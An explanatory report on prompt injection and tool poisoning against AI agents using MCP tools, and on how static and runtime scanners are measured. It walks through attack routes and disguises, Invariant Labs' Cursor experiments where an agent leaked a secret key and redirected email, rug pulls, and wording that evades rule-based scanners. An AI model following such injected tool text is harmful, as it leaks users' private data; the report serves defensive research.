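# Detecting prompt injection in AI agents' tools: how static and runtime scanners work, how they are measured, and how far their results generalise

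## Prompt injection through tools, and where a scanner can look

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It is particularly dangerous for AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools (functions that read files, search the web, send email and so on), reading what each tool returns and choosing the next call. An attacker who gets text into a tool's output could steer the agent, which may have access to the user's passwords, mailbox and source code.

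Scanners are programs that try to catch such text. Static scanners inspect a tool before the agent uses it, and runtime scanners monitor the agent while it works. What either can catch depends a good deal on where the attacker's text is and when the model reads it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents or tool results as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it predicts what comes next from all of them together. It lacks the separation found in a well-built database application, which keeps its commands apart from the values people type into a web form, so the database never runs a customer's surname as a command.

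*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the role tags that developers use to divide the text stream into sections for the user, the model's own reasoning and, in agents, tool output. The tags are meant as a defence, because the model should treat text under the tool tag as material to work on, not as instructions. But a tag is only one more cue in the same stream, and text that imitates a more privileged role can outweigh it. In the paper's experiments, the degree of role confusion predicts which injections succeed. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, says that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

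An agent whose model was trained to ignore every instruction outside the user's own messages would be much less useful, because some of those instructions are legitimate. The model needs a tool's description to know when to call the tool. The official specification for one widely used tool standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), includes an error message stating that a departure date must be in the future, which is returned so that the model can try again with a better date. Where text appears therefore helps the model infer who wrote it, but isn't enough to determine whether the model should act on it.

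David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text meant to override or extract the operator's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool output. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines. In one case, text on a web page that was invisible to human visitors steered the chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, who has made an innocent request and may never see the text that changed the result.

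Greshake and colleagues compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running arbitrary code. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a processor executes every valid instruction it receives, while a model follows injected instructions only some of the time.

### One exchange with a weather tool

Many agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCP-38*). The tools are offered by servers, which are programs running on the user's own machine or elsewhere. The application the user works in runs one client for each server it connects to.

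In an invented example, a user has connected her assistant to two servers. One is legitimate and reads and writes files on her computer. The other, which she downloaded from a public registry, offers weather forecasts, and its author is malicious. The description of the forecast tool opens with an ordinary sentence about temperature and rain, followed by an instruction for the model to open a private file on the computer and pass its contents to the tool along with the name of the city.

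The request for the private file enters the model's context (the text it works from) before she types anything. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, the client asks each server for its tool list. The server returns a name, a display title, a description and an input schema for every tool. The schema is a machine-readable list of the parameters that the tool accepts. The application merges the lists from all the servers into one registry and makes it available to the model. This puts the request beside the descriptions of the legitimate file tools, and nothing in the protocol vets it. Shen and colleagues note that the description is unconstrained free text, and that the schema can hold a further description for each parameter, which the model also reads.

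Now she asks whether it will rain in New York. The model selects the forecast tool and fills in its parameters. If the injection works, the model first calls the legitimate file tool, then puts what it found into the forecast request. The client routes the forecast call to the weather server, which returns a result, and the application adds that result to the conversation for the model to read.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, mark three places in such an exchange where attacker text can enter, and each matters at its own moment:

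- the tool description, while the model plans what to do;
- the descriptions inside the schema, while it fills in the arguments of a call;
- the tool's response, while it works out what to do with the result.

A benign server can return a poisoned response. For example, a forecast tool that fetches a public web page will pass on whatever a stranger has planted there. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients validate results before passing them to the model and that a person always be able to refuse a call. It includes no test for recognising an injected result.

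Agent skills add a fourth route. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. Our user might install a trip-planning skill that explains how to compare forecasts and includes a script for doing so. An attacker who writes such a skill can put the request for the private file in the instructions, but this works only if the model follows the request. The attacker can instead have the script copy the file, so that the model only has to run the script. Because users install skills for their instructions, the presence of commands in a skill doesn't show that it is malicious.

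### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means placing an indirect prompt injection in a tool's description or schema. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. The attack described in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) relies on the model receiving the full description while the user typically sees only a shortened version or the tool's name.

The company's researchers tried the attack on Cursor, a coding agent. They gave it a tool for adding two numbers, and the tool's description also asked for private files. Cursor read the user's configuration file and a secret login key and sent both to the server. It showed a confirmation dialog before the call, but the dialog hid the part of the input that contained the key, so a user who clicked "approve" would have thought the call only added two numbers.

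In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server alongside the malicious one. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs call this attack shadowing, and it did not require the user to add any numbers.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a set of test cases on that principle, in which the agent never runs the poisoned tool and a legitimate tool carries out the harmful step. They also found that malicious texts written for tool outputs almost never worked when moved into tool descriptions. Their explanation is that a bare command works in a tool output because the model reads it in the middle of a task, whereas a description is in the context from the start, so its command needs a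 condition that tells the model when to act. If that is right, a scanner that has learned what attacks look like in one place has learned rather little about what they look like in the other.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a delivery route, a disguise or a goal. These three vary independently, so each attack belongs to one family of each kind. The attack in the forecast tool above is delivered through a description and disguised as an ordinary request, and its goal is to make the agent take an action.

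| Grouped by | Family | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Tool description | The tool list contains the request for the private file |
| Route | Schema | A note beside the "city" parameter contains it |
| Route | Tool output | The malicious server returns it along with the forecast |
| Route | Skill | A trip-planning skill contains it, or a script copies the file |
| Route | Web page | An honest tool fetches a page where a stranger has planted it |
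| Disguise | Plain command | The text orders the model to fetch the file and gives no reason |
| Disguise | Ordinary-looking request | The text presents the file as a setting that the forecast needs |
| Disguise | Encoded or hidden text | A human reader sees gibberish, or nothing |
| Disguise | Other language | The description is in English and the request is in German |
| Disguise | Split or delayed instruction | Two tools each hold half the request, or it applies only when the user mentions travel |
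| Goal | Action | The agent sends the file to the attacker |
| Goal | Irrelevant task | The agent drops the forecast and writes a poem |
| Goal | Altered answer | The agent reports sunshine although the forecast is for a storm |

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone building realistic tests disguise the attack as an ordinary-looking request. The tool description they offer as a model contains a trigger (when to act), the malicious action itself and a plausible justification, such as a security check. Each part could appear in an honest description. Real tools have preconditions, and some need to read files, so a scanner has to determine whether a particular tool should need a particular file.

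Shaikh and Montaruli list encoded and hidden instructions separately. An encoded instruction is visible as a jumble of characters, and the model has to decode it before it can follow it. A hidden instruction uses characters that don't show on a screen, and the model can read it without decoding. A check for invisible characters would find hidden instructions but miss encoded ones.

Attackers can split an injection or delay part of it so that a scanner doesn't have the whole text at once. Greshake and colleagues described a version of this in 2023, in which a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from another source. Anyone inspecting the short text sees only a request to open a link.

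Of the attacker's goals, making the agent take actions gets the most attention, for good reason. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and MCP tools make that easy to do. Altered answers are harder to notice. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising, none of which requires the agent to make an extra tool call.

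Researchers haven't agreed on one list of attack families. Shaikh and Montaruli sort attacks into 25 classes by root cause and point of entry. Shen and colleagues list 38 threats, many of them unrelated to injection, and group them mainly by the kind of remedy each needs. Two papers that report on "tool poisoning" may therefore have tested quite different texts.

### What each scanner can see, and when

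A static scanner inspects a tool description or a skill without running it. In the weather example, it can read the poisoned description and schema as soon as the server returns its list of tools, and it can read every file in the trip-planning skill, including scripts. It can also take longer over its checks, because no user is waiting for a forecast. But it cannot read tool outputs or web pages that the agent hasn't fetched yet, and if the weather server runs on someone else's machine, it cannot read the server's code either. The labels that servers attach to their tools don't help much. A server may mark a tool as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stress that every such label is a hint, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server.

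Even a correct static verdict can go out of date. In a rug pull, the user approves a tool while its description is clean, and the server later replaces the description with a poisoned one under the same name. Invariant Labs compare this to harmful updates of once-honest software packages. MCP allows tool lists to change because honest servers routinely add and revise tools. A client can subscribe to notices of these changes, but the server decides when to send them, so a malicious server can withhold them. Since the July 2026 revision, clients may also cache the tool list for a period that the server suggests (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). The list can also vary with the client's credentials, so a scanner using its own account may not receive the same list as the user.

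Invariant Labs proposes pinning as a remedy. The client stores a hash of the approved description (a short fingerprint computed from the text) and compares it with the current description's hash before using the tool. A different hash shows that the text has changed, but not whether the new text is harmful, so somebody has to review honest updates too. Pinning the description also doesn't prevent a remote server's code from being changed while the description stays the same.

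Runtime scanners work closer to the moment of harm, and there are two kinds. A text detector scores a piece of text, usually a tool output, as injected or benign. It fits best between the client and the model, where it can hold back a poisoned forecast before the model reads it. This position covers the routes a static scanner cannot reach. The detector can also examine a replaced description if the developer has it check tool lists as well as outputs, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check of descriptions in any of the agent frameworks they examined. Because a text detector judges wording, often one piece at a time, it is vulnerable to disguised instructions, and the two halves of a split instruction may each look harmless.

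A behaviour monitor watches actions such as tool calls, file reads and network traffic, regardless of how the attacker phrased the request. If the agent opens a private file to answer a question about rain, the monitor can detect that whether the injection was in English, German or invisible characters. It can prevent the theft if it can pause a call until it has checked it; otherwise it can only report the theft. It cannot detect a false forecast, because the agent called the right tool with the right city and then gave the wrong answer. Shadowing can also evade a monitor that checks only which tools the agent used. In the email experiment, the agent called only the trusted email tool, so the monitor would have had to compare the recipient's address in the call with the one the user had given.

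## How detection is measured

A scanner can miss an attack or flag something harmless. Text detectors usually give each item a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

### The usual measures

Researchers test a scanner by running it on items they know to be attacks or benign and counting four outcomes. True positives (TP) are attacks the scanner flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks it misses. False positives (FP) are benign items it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign items it lets through.

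| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | False alarms: a scanner that flags everything gets 100% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Missed attacks: a scanner that flags nothing gets 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Missed attacks, and how far the figure depends on the share of attacks in the test set |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The same dependence, and which kinds of benign item the scanner flags |
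| AUC | Probability that a random attack scores above a random benign item | Performance at the one threshold a deployment would use |
| TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at the threshold where FPR = 1% | Whether anyone could have found that threshold in advance |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and many papers on detectors report little else. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data of the kind it had trained on. It also flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. The researchers chose these prompts from public collections to provoke false alarms, so that fraction is not an estimate for ordinary use. The F1 score did not reveal the problem because the held-out data contained too little text of that kind.

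AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared several existing detectors on one test set and found that ranking them by AUC gave the wrong order for practical use. Meta's PromptGuard had the best AUC, at 0.874, against 0.765 for InjecGuard. But at a 1% false positive rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and PromptGuard only 12.8%.

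*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes ranking prompts by risk from deciding which to block. A detector can rank prompts well on average and still score many attacks just below a strict blocking threshold.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain injections. A text detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% flags 8 of the 10 injected outputs and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 8 / 108, meaning that only about 7% of its alarms are real attacks.

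In general, if π is the share of items that contain an attack (the base rate),

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The base rate of one in a thousand is invented, but precision falls as attacks get rarer. Test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign items, so their results don't show this drop. On a test set with 1,000 of each, the same detector would raise 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.88. On the 10,000 tool outputs, its F1 is 0.14.

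False alarms also add up within a task, because an agent reads several outputs before it finishes. When a detector flags one of them, the application either drops that output or stops and asks a person. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a single-author evaluation of fifteen detectors, therefore counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. If a task involves k benign outputs and the detector's errors are independent, then

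chance of a wrongly blocked task = 1 − (1 − FPR)^k.

At an FPR of 1%, a task with 5 outputs has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly blocked. With 20 outputs the chance is 18%, and with 200, which a long coding session might reach, it is 87%.

Real errors are not quite independent, so the formula can overestimate the share of tasks blocked. One detector in Liu's evaluation flagged 29.5% of benign outputs and would have blocked 59.8% of tasks, whereas the formula gives about 70% for the average of 3.5 outputs per task. False alarms that cluster in the same tasks lower the share, as does variation in task length. The formula is good enough for a first estimate, but counting blocked tasks directly is more accurate for anyone who has the agent's own outputs.

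### The case for a low false-positive rate

Jacob and colleagues built their PromptShield test set around the base-rate problem. They consider two settings: an application developer could run a detector on the requests that one application sends to a model, or the model's provider could run it on all incoming traffic. The provider's job is harder because much of its traffic is ordinary chatbot conversation, and people who are chatting have no reason to inject instructions into their own requests. Almost every alarm on these conversations is therefore false and blocks an honest user.

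Jacob and colleagues propose choosing the false positive rate (FPR) first. The tester decides how many false alarms are tolerable, finds the threshold that produces that rate, and then measures the detection rate at that threshold. They do this at FPRs of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

In one evaluation, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and flagged 2.9% of benign items. The evaluators doubted that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate fell to about 1% also cut the detection rate to 12.8%. Meta's own evaluation had reported 71% at the same false positive rate, which shows how much the detection rate depends on the test data, even with a good measure.

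The detector that Jacob and colleagues trained did much better, catching 94.8% of attacks at 1% FPR and 65.3% at 0.1%. On the 10,000 tool outputs above, it would catch nine or ten attacks and raise 100 false alarms at 1% FPR, or catch six or seven and raise 10 at 0.1%. The lower FPR would raise precision from about 9% to about 40%, but the detector would miss roughly three more attacks.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and what happens after an alarm. More false alarms may be justified for an agent that can move money than for a chatbot. More are also tolerable if an alarm only sends the output to a slower check; Akinrele and Gowda mention passing uncertain cases to a more expensive model or a person. The argument for a very low FPR is strongest where an alarm blocks the user outright, as in the setup Jacob and colleagues have in mind.

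A TPR measured at a fixed FPR may also be hard to achieve in deployment, because the operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic. Jacob and colleagues set each threshold on the same data they used to score the detectors, and they write that they should have used separate data. Liu made the same choice and acknowledges that it favours the detectors. Thresholds can also be unstable. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the threshold that maximised F1 on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

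Small test sets make this worse. One of Liu's sets has 585 benign outputs, so at 1% FPR the threshold depends on about six of them, those with the highest scores. For one LLM judge (a general language model prompted to give the verdict), a few high-scoring benign outputs made the detection rate so uncertain that its 95% interval ran from 27% to 75%.

### Four things that papers call detection

Two detection rates may not be comparable even when the measure is sound, because the scanners may have been checking for different things. Papers use "detection" for at least four different findings.

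Some detectors check whether a text contains an instruction. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) describes one, trained on data that combined Wikipedia text with a collection of instructions. This approach makes sense if tool outputs should contain only information. But a weather forecast may tell people to carry an umbrella, and flagging that instruction would not help the user.

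Another verdict is that a package is malicious. It suits agent skills, because the scanner judges a whole folder. If only the script in the trip-planning skill were harmful, a scanner that flagged the skill as malicious would be right, even though it had found no prompt injection.

A scanner may also mark the location of the harmful passage. The accuracy of that location matters when the defence removes the passage and passes on the rest. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptArmor as using a language model to find the injected text, then deleting it by approximate matching. If such a system flagged the poisoned forecast but deleted the wrong sentence, the injection would still reach the agent, but a tester counting flags would record a true positive.

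Finally, testing a scanner alone does not show whether the attacks it detects would have worked. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once it gets past the detector, and they state that the model behind the detector may not follow it. The number of attacks that get past a detector can be much larger than the number the model follows. When Wang and colleagues moved tool-output attacks into tool descriptions, one model followed 0.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. A scanner that missed all of these attacks would have a detection rate of zero, even though that model followed almost none of them.

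### Attack success rate measures the agent

Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, divided by the number of attempts. It depends heavily on the model. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) tested 25 models on the same attacks, and the ASR ranged from 5% for ChatGLM-6B to 31% for GPT-4. A scanner reading those attacks would have had the same detection rate for every model, because the texts were identical. More capable models tended to have a higher ASR on the text tasks, perhaps because they are better at following instructions of any kind. A low ASR can therefore mean that a model was too weak to carry out the attack.

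Researchers also differ on which outcomes to count. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports successful attacks as a share of valid replies, leaving out those that cannot be interpreted, such as replies in the wrong format. It counts data theft as successful only if the agent both fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker. Wang and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, because their attacks are meant to work through legitimate tools. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures in their analysis, although the attacker's text had changed the agent's behaviour each time.

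A tester can combine a scanner with an agent and measure the ASR of the pair. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* does this by running its detector first, attacking the model with whatever the detector lets through, and dividing the successes by the total number of samples. If flagged items never reach the agent,

ASR with the scanner = (1 − TPR) × share of missed attacks that the agent follows.

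The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the scanner and the agent, so it can't show on its own which of two scanners is better. If a scanner catches 80% of attacks and the agent follows a quarter of the rest, the ASR is 5%. It is also 5% if the scanner catches 50% and the agent follows a tenth of the rest.

The ASR can also fall because the defence has stopped the agent from working. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a prompt-injection detector on τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work to which they had added attacks. The detector cut the ASR from 56% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 52% to 7%. They therefore report the ASR alongside two utility figures, the shares of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

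Faults in a benchmark can also distort the ASR. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that another test set, Agent Security Bench, gave the agent the attacker's tools and then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 74% to 9%.

### The main test sets

Five test sets appear repeatedly in detection research. Only NotInject was designed for detectors, while the other four measure whether a model or an agent follows injected instructions.

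| Test set | Built to test | Contents and size |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Language models | Emails, web articles, tables, texts to summarise and coding questions, with 250 attacker instructions; 626,250 training prompts and 86,250 test prompts |
| InjecAgent | Agents | Simulated tool outputs with an instruction planted in them; 1,054 cases, each in two versions |
| AgentDojo | Agents | Simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work; 949 attack cases by Bhagwatkar and colleagues' count |
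| NotInject | Detectors | Benign prompts that contain words common in injections |
| MCPTox | Agents | Poisoned tool descriptions for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools; 1,348 cases |

The large test-case totals come from combining a smaller number of parts. Yi and colleagues place each BIPIA attack at the beginning, middle and end of each document, so the 86,250 test prompts contain only 125 different attacker instructions. Zhan and colleagues combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get the 1,054 InjecAgent cases. They then make a second version of each case by putting the same sentence, an order to ignore everything earlier, before the attack. A detector that recognised only that sentence would catch half of the resulting 2,108 cases.

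AgentDojo is more flexible, because the agent works in a simulated environment where its actions have effects. The software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. According to Liu, all the attackers' goals in AgentDojo are actions, such as sending money, so it doesn't test attacks that only alter an answer. BIPIA covers both altered answers and irrelevant tasks.

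MCPTox covers three patterns of tool poisoning. In the first, the user asks for the poisoned tool's advertised function. In the second, the tool is presented as a background check that applies to other tools. In the third, the tool's description changes the details of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. MCPTox reports a total of 1,348 cases, but its counts for the three patterns add up to 1,497, so results that cite the set's size should be read with some care.

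NotInject measures over-defence, which means flagging benign text because it superficially resembles an attack. All its prompts are benign, but they include words such as "ignore" that a detector may have learned to associate with injections. Shire and Kim report its creators' warning that it may understate the problem, because realistic benign prompts are more varied.

Researchers have since reused the agent test sets to score detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) ran a detector based largely on text patterns over all 2,108 InjecAgent cases, and Liu built detector tests from BIPIA and AgentDojo, though Liu notes that their creators did not design them for this use. Every InjecAgent case contains an attack, so a tester using only these cases can measure a detection rate but not an FPR, and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. To measure false alarms, the tester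 also has to find benign tool outputs and confirm that they are benign.

### Labelling tool outputs

Liu obtains benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, where every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, called the ground truth. Liu runs those calls in the normal environment, without a language model, and records what each tool returns. The outputs are benign because the environment contains no attack. This clean replay gives 339 outputs from 97 tasks.

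To get injected outputs, Liu puts an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and runs the same calls again. Liu then compares each output with the one from the first, clean run, and labels it as injected if the two differ, since it then carries the attack, or as benign if they are identical, since the attack did not reach it. Liu calls this method differential replay. Three attack templates yield 432 injected outputs and 585 benign ones.

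Leaving the language model out keeps the tool calls the same in both runs. If a model were included, an injection in the second run might cause it to call different tools, and the later outputs would then have no counterparts in the first run.

Liu applied the same idea to τ-bench, which has no built-in places for attacks, by putting the InjecAgent instructions in product names, because outside sellers would write those on a real marketplace. This produced 584 injected outputs to compare with 1,533 clean ones.

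A simpler way to label outputs is substring matching, which means searching each output for the exact text of the attack. Liu tried this first, but it failed because AgentDojo presents tool outputs in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and the conversion re-wraps long passages and alters some characters. The model can still read the attack, but the output no longer contains its exact text. As a result, the search labelled every output carrying one of the three attack templates as benign.

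An error like that distorts both rates. When a detector correctly flags one of the mislabelled outputs, the tester records a false alarm, which raises the FPR. The tester also leaves the attack out of the detection rate, whether or not the detector caught it. The final figures would not reveal the mistake, and it would hurt a good detector's results most.

Differential replay requires tools that return the same result each time they receive the same call. A live weather service wouldn't qualify, because two runs an hour apart could differ without any attack. The method also records only the outputs on the correct path through a task, whereas a real agent takes wrong turns and reads other outputs. Both of Liu's benchmarks are simulations with tidy records, and Liu expects the absolute figures to change on the messier web pages and long documents that deployed agents read.

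## Static scanning of tool descriptions

In three recent tests, simple rules caught fewer than half of tool poisoning attacks. This ought to be one of the easier injections to catch, because a tool description is usually short and a scanner can read it before the model does. Trained classifiers have scored perfectly, but on attacks from the same collection as their training data.

### A scan, step by step

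Snyk Agent Scan (formerly Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan) and Cisco's MCP Scanner are open-source programs that inspect a server before an agent uses it. A thorough scan has six steps, though not every scanner performs all of them.

The scanner first requests the server's tool list, as an agent's client would. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the scanner has to start the server's program to get the list, and a malicious program can do damage as soon as it starts. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) avoids this with MCPInspect, a scanner that extracts the descriptions from published source code. MCPInspect misses tools that a program adds to its list dynamically, and a remote server may not be running the code its author published.

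Next, the scanner normalises the text. It records any characters that don't show on a screen and converts the rest to a standard form, so that an invisible character in the middle of a word doesn't stop the rules in the next step from matching that word. Hidden characters are suspicious but don't prove an attack, since Arabic and Hebrew text and some emoji use them legitimately. This step may also matter less than it seems, because none of 209 runs succeeded when Shaikh and Montaruli tried attacks based on Unicode encoding on real agents.

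The third step is to match rules against names, descriptions and schemas. Cisco's scanner uses YARA, a pattern-matching language that malware analysts developed to describe suspicious files. The scanner's ten bundled rule sets search descriptions and schemas for wording typical of tool poisoning, credential theft, data exfiltration and several kinds of code injection.

Rules about names can be simpler, such as rejecting a tool whose name duplicates one from another server. Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, refuses such duplicates, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that this blocked 14 of their 45 attack scenarios without inspecting the descriptions. But the rule can also block legitimate tools, since two legitimate email servers may both offer a tool called "send_email".

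Some scanners, including Cisco's, can then pass the description to an LLM judge, which may recognise a malicious request in wording that the rules don't cover. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, compared several scanners on descriptions written to make an agent choose the attacker's tool. Three scanners that combine keyword rules with other checks, one of them credited to Invariant Labs, flagged every description that carried an attention-grabbing tag. On a second set, which gave the model blunt orders without the tag, none of the three flagged more than about 2%. The benefit of adding an LLM judge depends on which one is used, since one judge flagged 85% of the second set and another prompt-based detector flagged only 9%.

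None of these scanners flagged more than about 4% of the descriptions that sounded like ordinary product copy. Such a description may contain no harmful instructions because the harm is in the tool's code, which leaves very little for a scanner to detect if it checks only the description.

The last two steps, known as pinning, defend against rug pulls, in which a tool is changed after it has been approved. The scanner stores a hash of each approved tool's description and schema, then compares it with a new hash at the next connection. If the hashes differ, the client can block the tool until someone reviews the new text.

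Shaikh and Montaruli propose this comparison but did not test it. The main uncertainties are how often legitimate servers change their descriptions and how carefully users would read the changes after many updates. None of the twelve agent frameworks in the study compares successive tool lists. All twelve request the list at most once per session, so a comparison at each connection would be enough for them. A client that accepts updates during a session would have to repeat the comparison after each update.

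Someone else can also gain control of a server. Li and Gao found 516 registry listings that pointed to GitHub accounts whose owners had deleted or renamed them, leaving the old account names free for anyone to register. A stranger who registered one could publish a new description under a name that users already trust. Pinning would alert users who had approved the original, but someone installing the server for the first time would have no earlier hash to compare it with.

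### Three simple checks on 45 attack scenarios

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that runs when a client registers a tool. It has three checks, none of which needs a language model. The first looks for instruction patterns, such as an imperative verb followed by a tool name or a web address. The second looks for text in two common encodings, and the third flags any description longer than 500 characters.

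They ran the scanner on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten public servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Benign descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 (44.4%) | 6 (4.8%) |
| Encoded content | 0 | 1 (0.8%) |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 (4.4%) | 3 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 (44.4%) | 9 (7.2%) |

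The instruction check accounts for every detection. The length check found only two scenarios, both of which the instruction check also caught. The encoding check found none, because the encoded attacks used neither of the two encodings it recognises. The scanner would have done better on this test set without these two checks, which added three false alarms, though the encoding check could help on a set that uses encodings it recognises.

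The two columns use different units. Each scenario has about two descriptions, and the scanner rejects the scenario if it flags any of them. The false-positive rate is per description, but users install whole servers, and the ten benign servers averaged more than twelve descriptions each. If false alarms were independent, a server with twelve tools would have a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is likely to be lower because false alarms probably cluster, since a developer who writes one description in a certain style will write others that way.

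Six of the nine false alarms came from benign descriptions that named another tool on the same server. For example, a tool description on a file server might include an instruction to use a different tool for text files, which reduces the model's mistakes. Shadowing also places instructions for using one tool in another tool's description, so the rule cannot distinguish it from these benign instructions by sentence structure.

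Ignoring references to tools on the same server would remove those six false alarms and lower the rate to 2.4%, but it could also let some attacks through, because an attacker's server can offer several tools. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments on agents, about half of the successful attacks (1,067 of 2,113) included a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Nobody has measured how many attacks the scanner would miss with this exemption.

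The scanner missed 25 scenarios. It could not have caught some of them, because the attack arrives in a tool's response or another resource. Others were in the description but were worded as a policy statement, written in another language or made up of invisible Unicode characters. A detection rate counts all these misses equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. The Unicode attacks never worked on the agents, whereas descriptions that switched to Chinese or German and presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time. A scanner that caught these foreign-language attacks but missed the Unicode ones would be much more useful than one that caught only the Unicode ones, even if both had the same detection rate.

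Shaikh and Montaruli call scanning a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder. That limited benefit seems reasonable for a program that costs almost nothing to run.

### Cisco's rules against tampered servers

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested a scanner already in use. They wrote malicious changes to 31 real MCP servers by hand, producing 82 malicious versions that imitated what an attacker might do after taking over a software package. They then recorded an agent working with the servers and counted a session as an attack only if the malicious change had its intended effect.

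Cisco's MCP Scanner flagged 116 of the 731 attack sessions, or 15.9%. It ran offline with its ten rule sets and without the LLM judge, so the result applies only to the rules.

One of two reasons for the misses is that 52 of the 82 malicious versions had the same server names, descriptions and schemas as the originals. No scanner of descriptions could have told these versions from the originals, however good its rules. Some of these servers secretly logged the user's requests or read a credential file while doing their advertised job, and others put an injection in a tool's response.

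The other 30 versions did change what the server advertised, but the scanner's rules didn't match the new descriptions. One of Cisco's rule sets, for coercive descriptions, looks for particular stock phrases. The tampered descriptions made the same sort of demand in other words, such as requiring an unrelated step before every query.

King and colleagues don't divide the 731 sessions between these two causes. If the sessions were spread evenly over the 82 versions, about 267 would have involved a visible change, and the rules would have caught at most 43% of those. This estimate is rough, because some versions probably produced more successful attacks than others.

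*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the second cause, unfamiliar wording, more cleanly. It tested Cisco's unmodified rules on 48 poisoned descriptions from MCPTox. Every one of these attacks is in the description, so unseen changes to a server's code cannot explain a miss. The rules caught 10 of the 48 (21%) and flagged 6 of 94 benign descriptions. Unfamiliar wording alone is evidently enough to defeat most of the rules.

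The false-positive rate in the test by King and colleagues is harder to interpret because the 1,140 sessions that didn't count as attacks include some in which a malicious version was installed but never took effect. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in one of those sessions, the test would record a false alarm. The scanner flagged 16.3% of all the non-attack sessions, slightly more than its detection rate, which makes it look no better than chance. The 6 in 94 from Mattsson and colleagues is a better guide to how often the rules flag honest descriptions.

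The detection rate also depends on how King and colleagues built the corpus, because they decided how many malicious versions would leave the description unchanged and how the rest would be worded. Cisco's rules encode patterns from published examples of tool poisoning, so they would have done much better on a corpus copied from those examples. The 731 sessions come from only 82 versions, about nine each, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The 15.9% figure shows that the rules can fail badly on attacks that the people who wrote them hadn't seen, but it doesn't estimate how the rules would perform on attacks in circulation.

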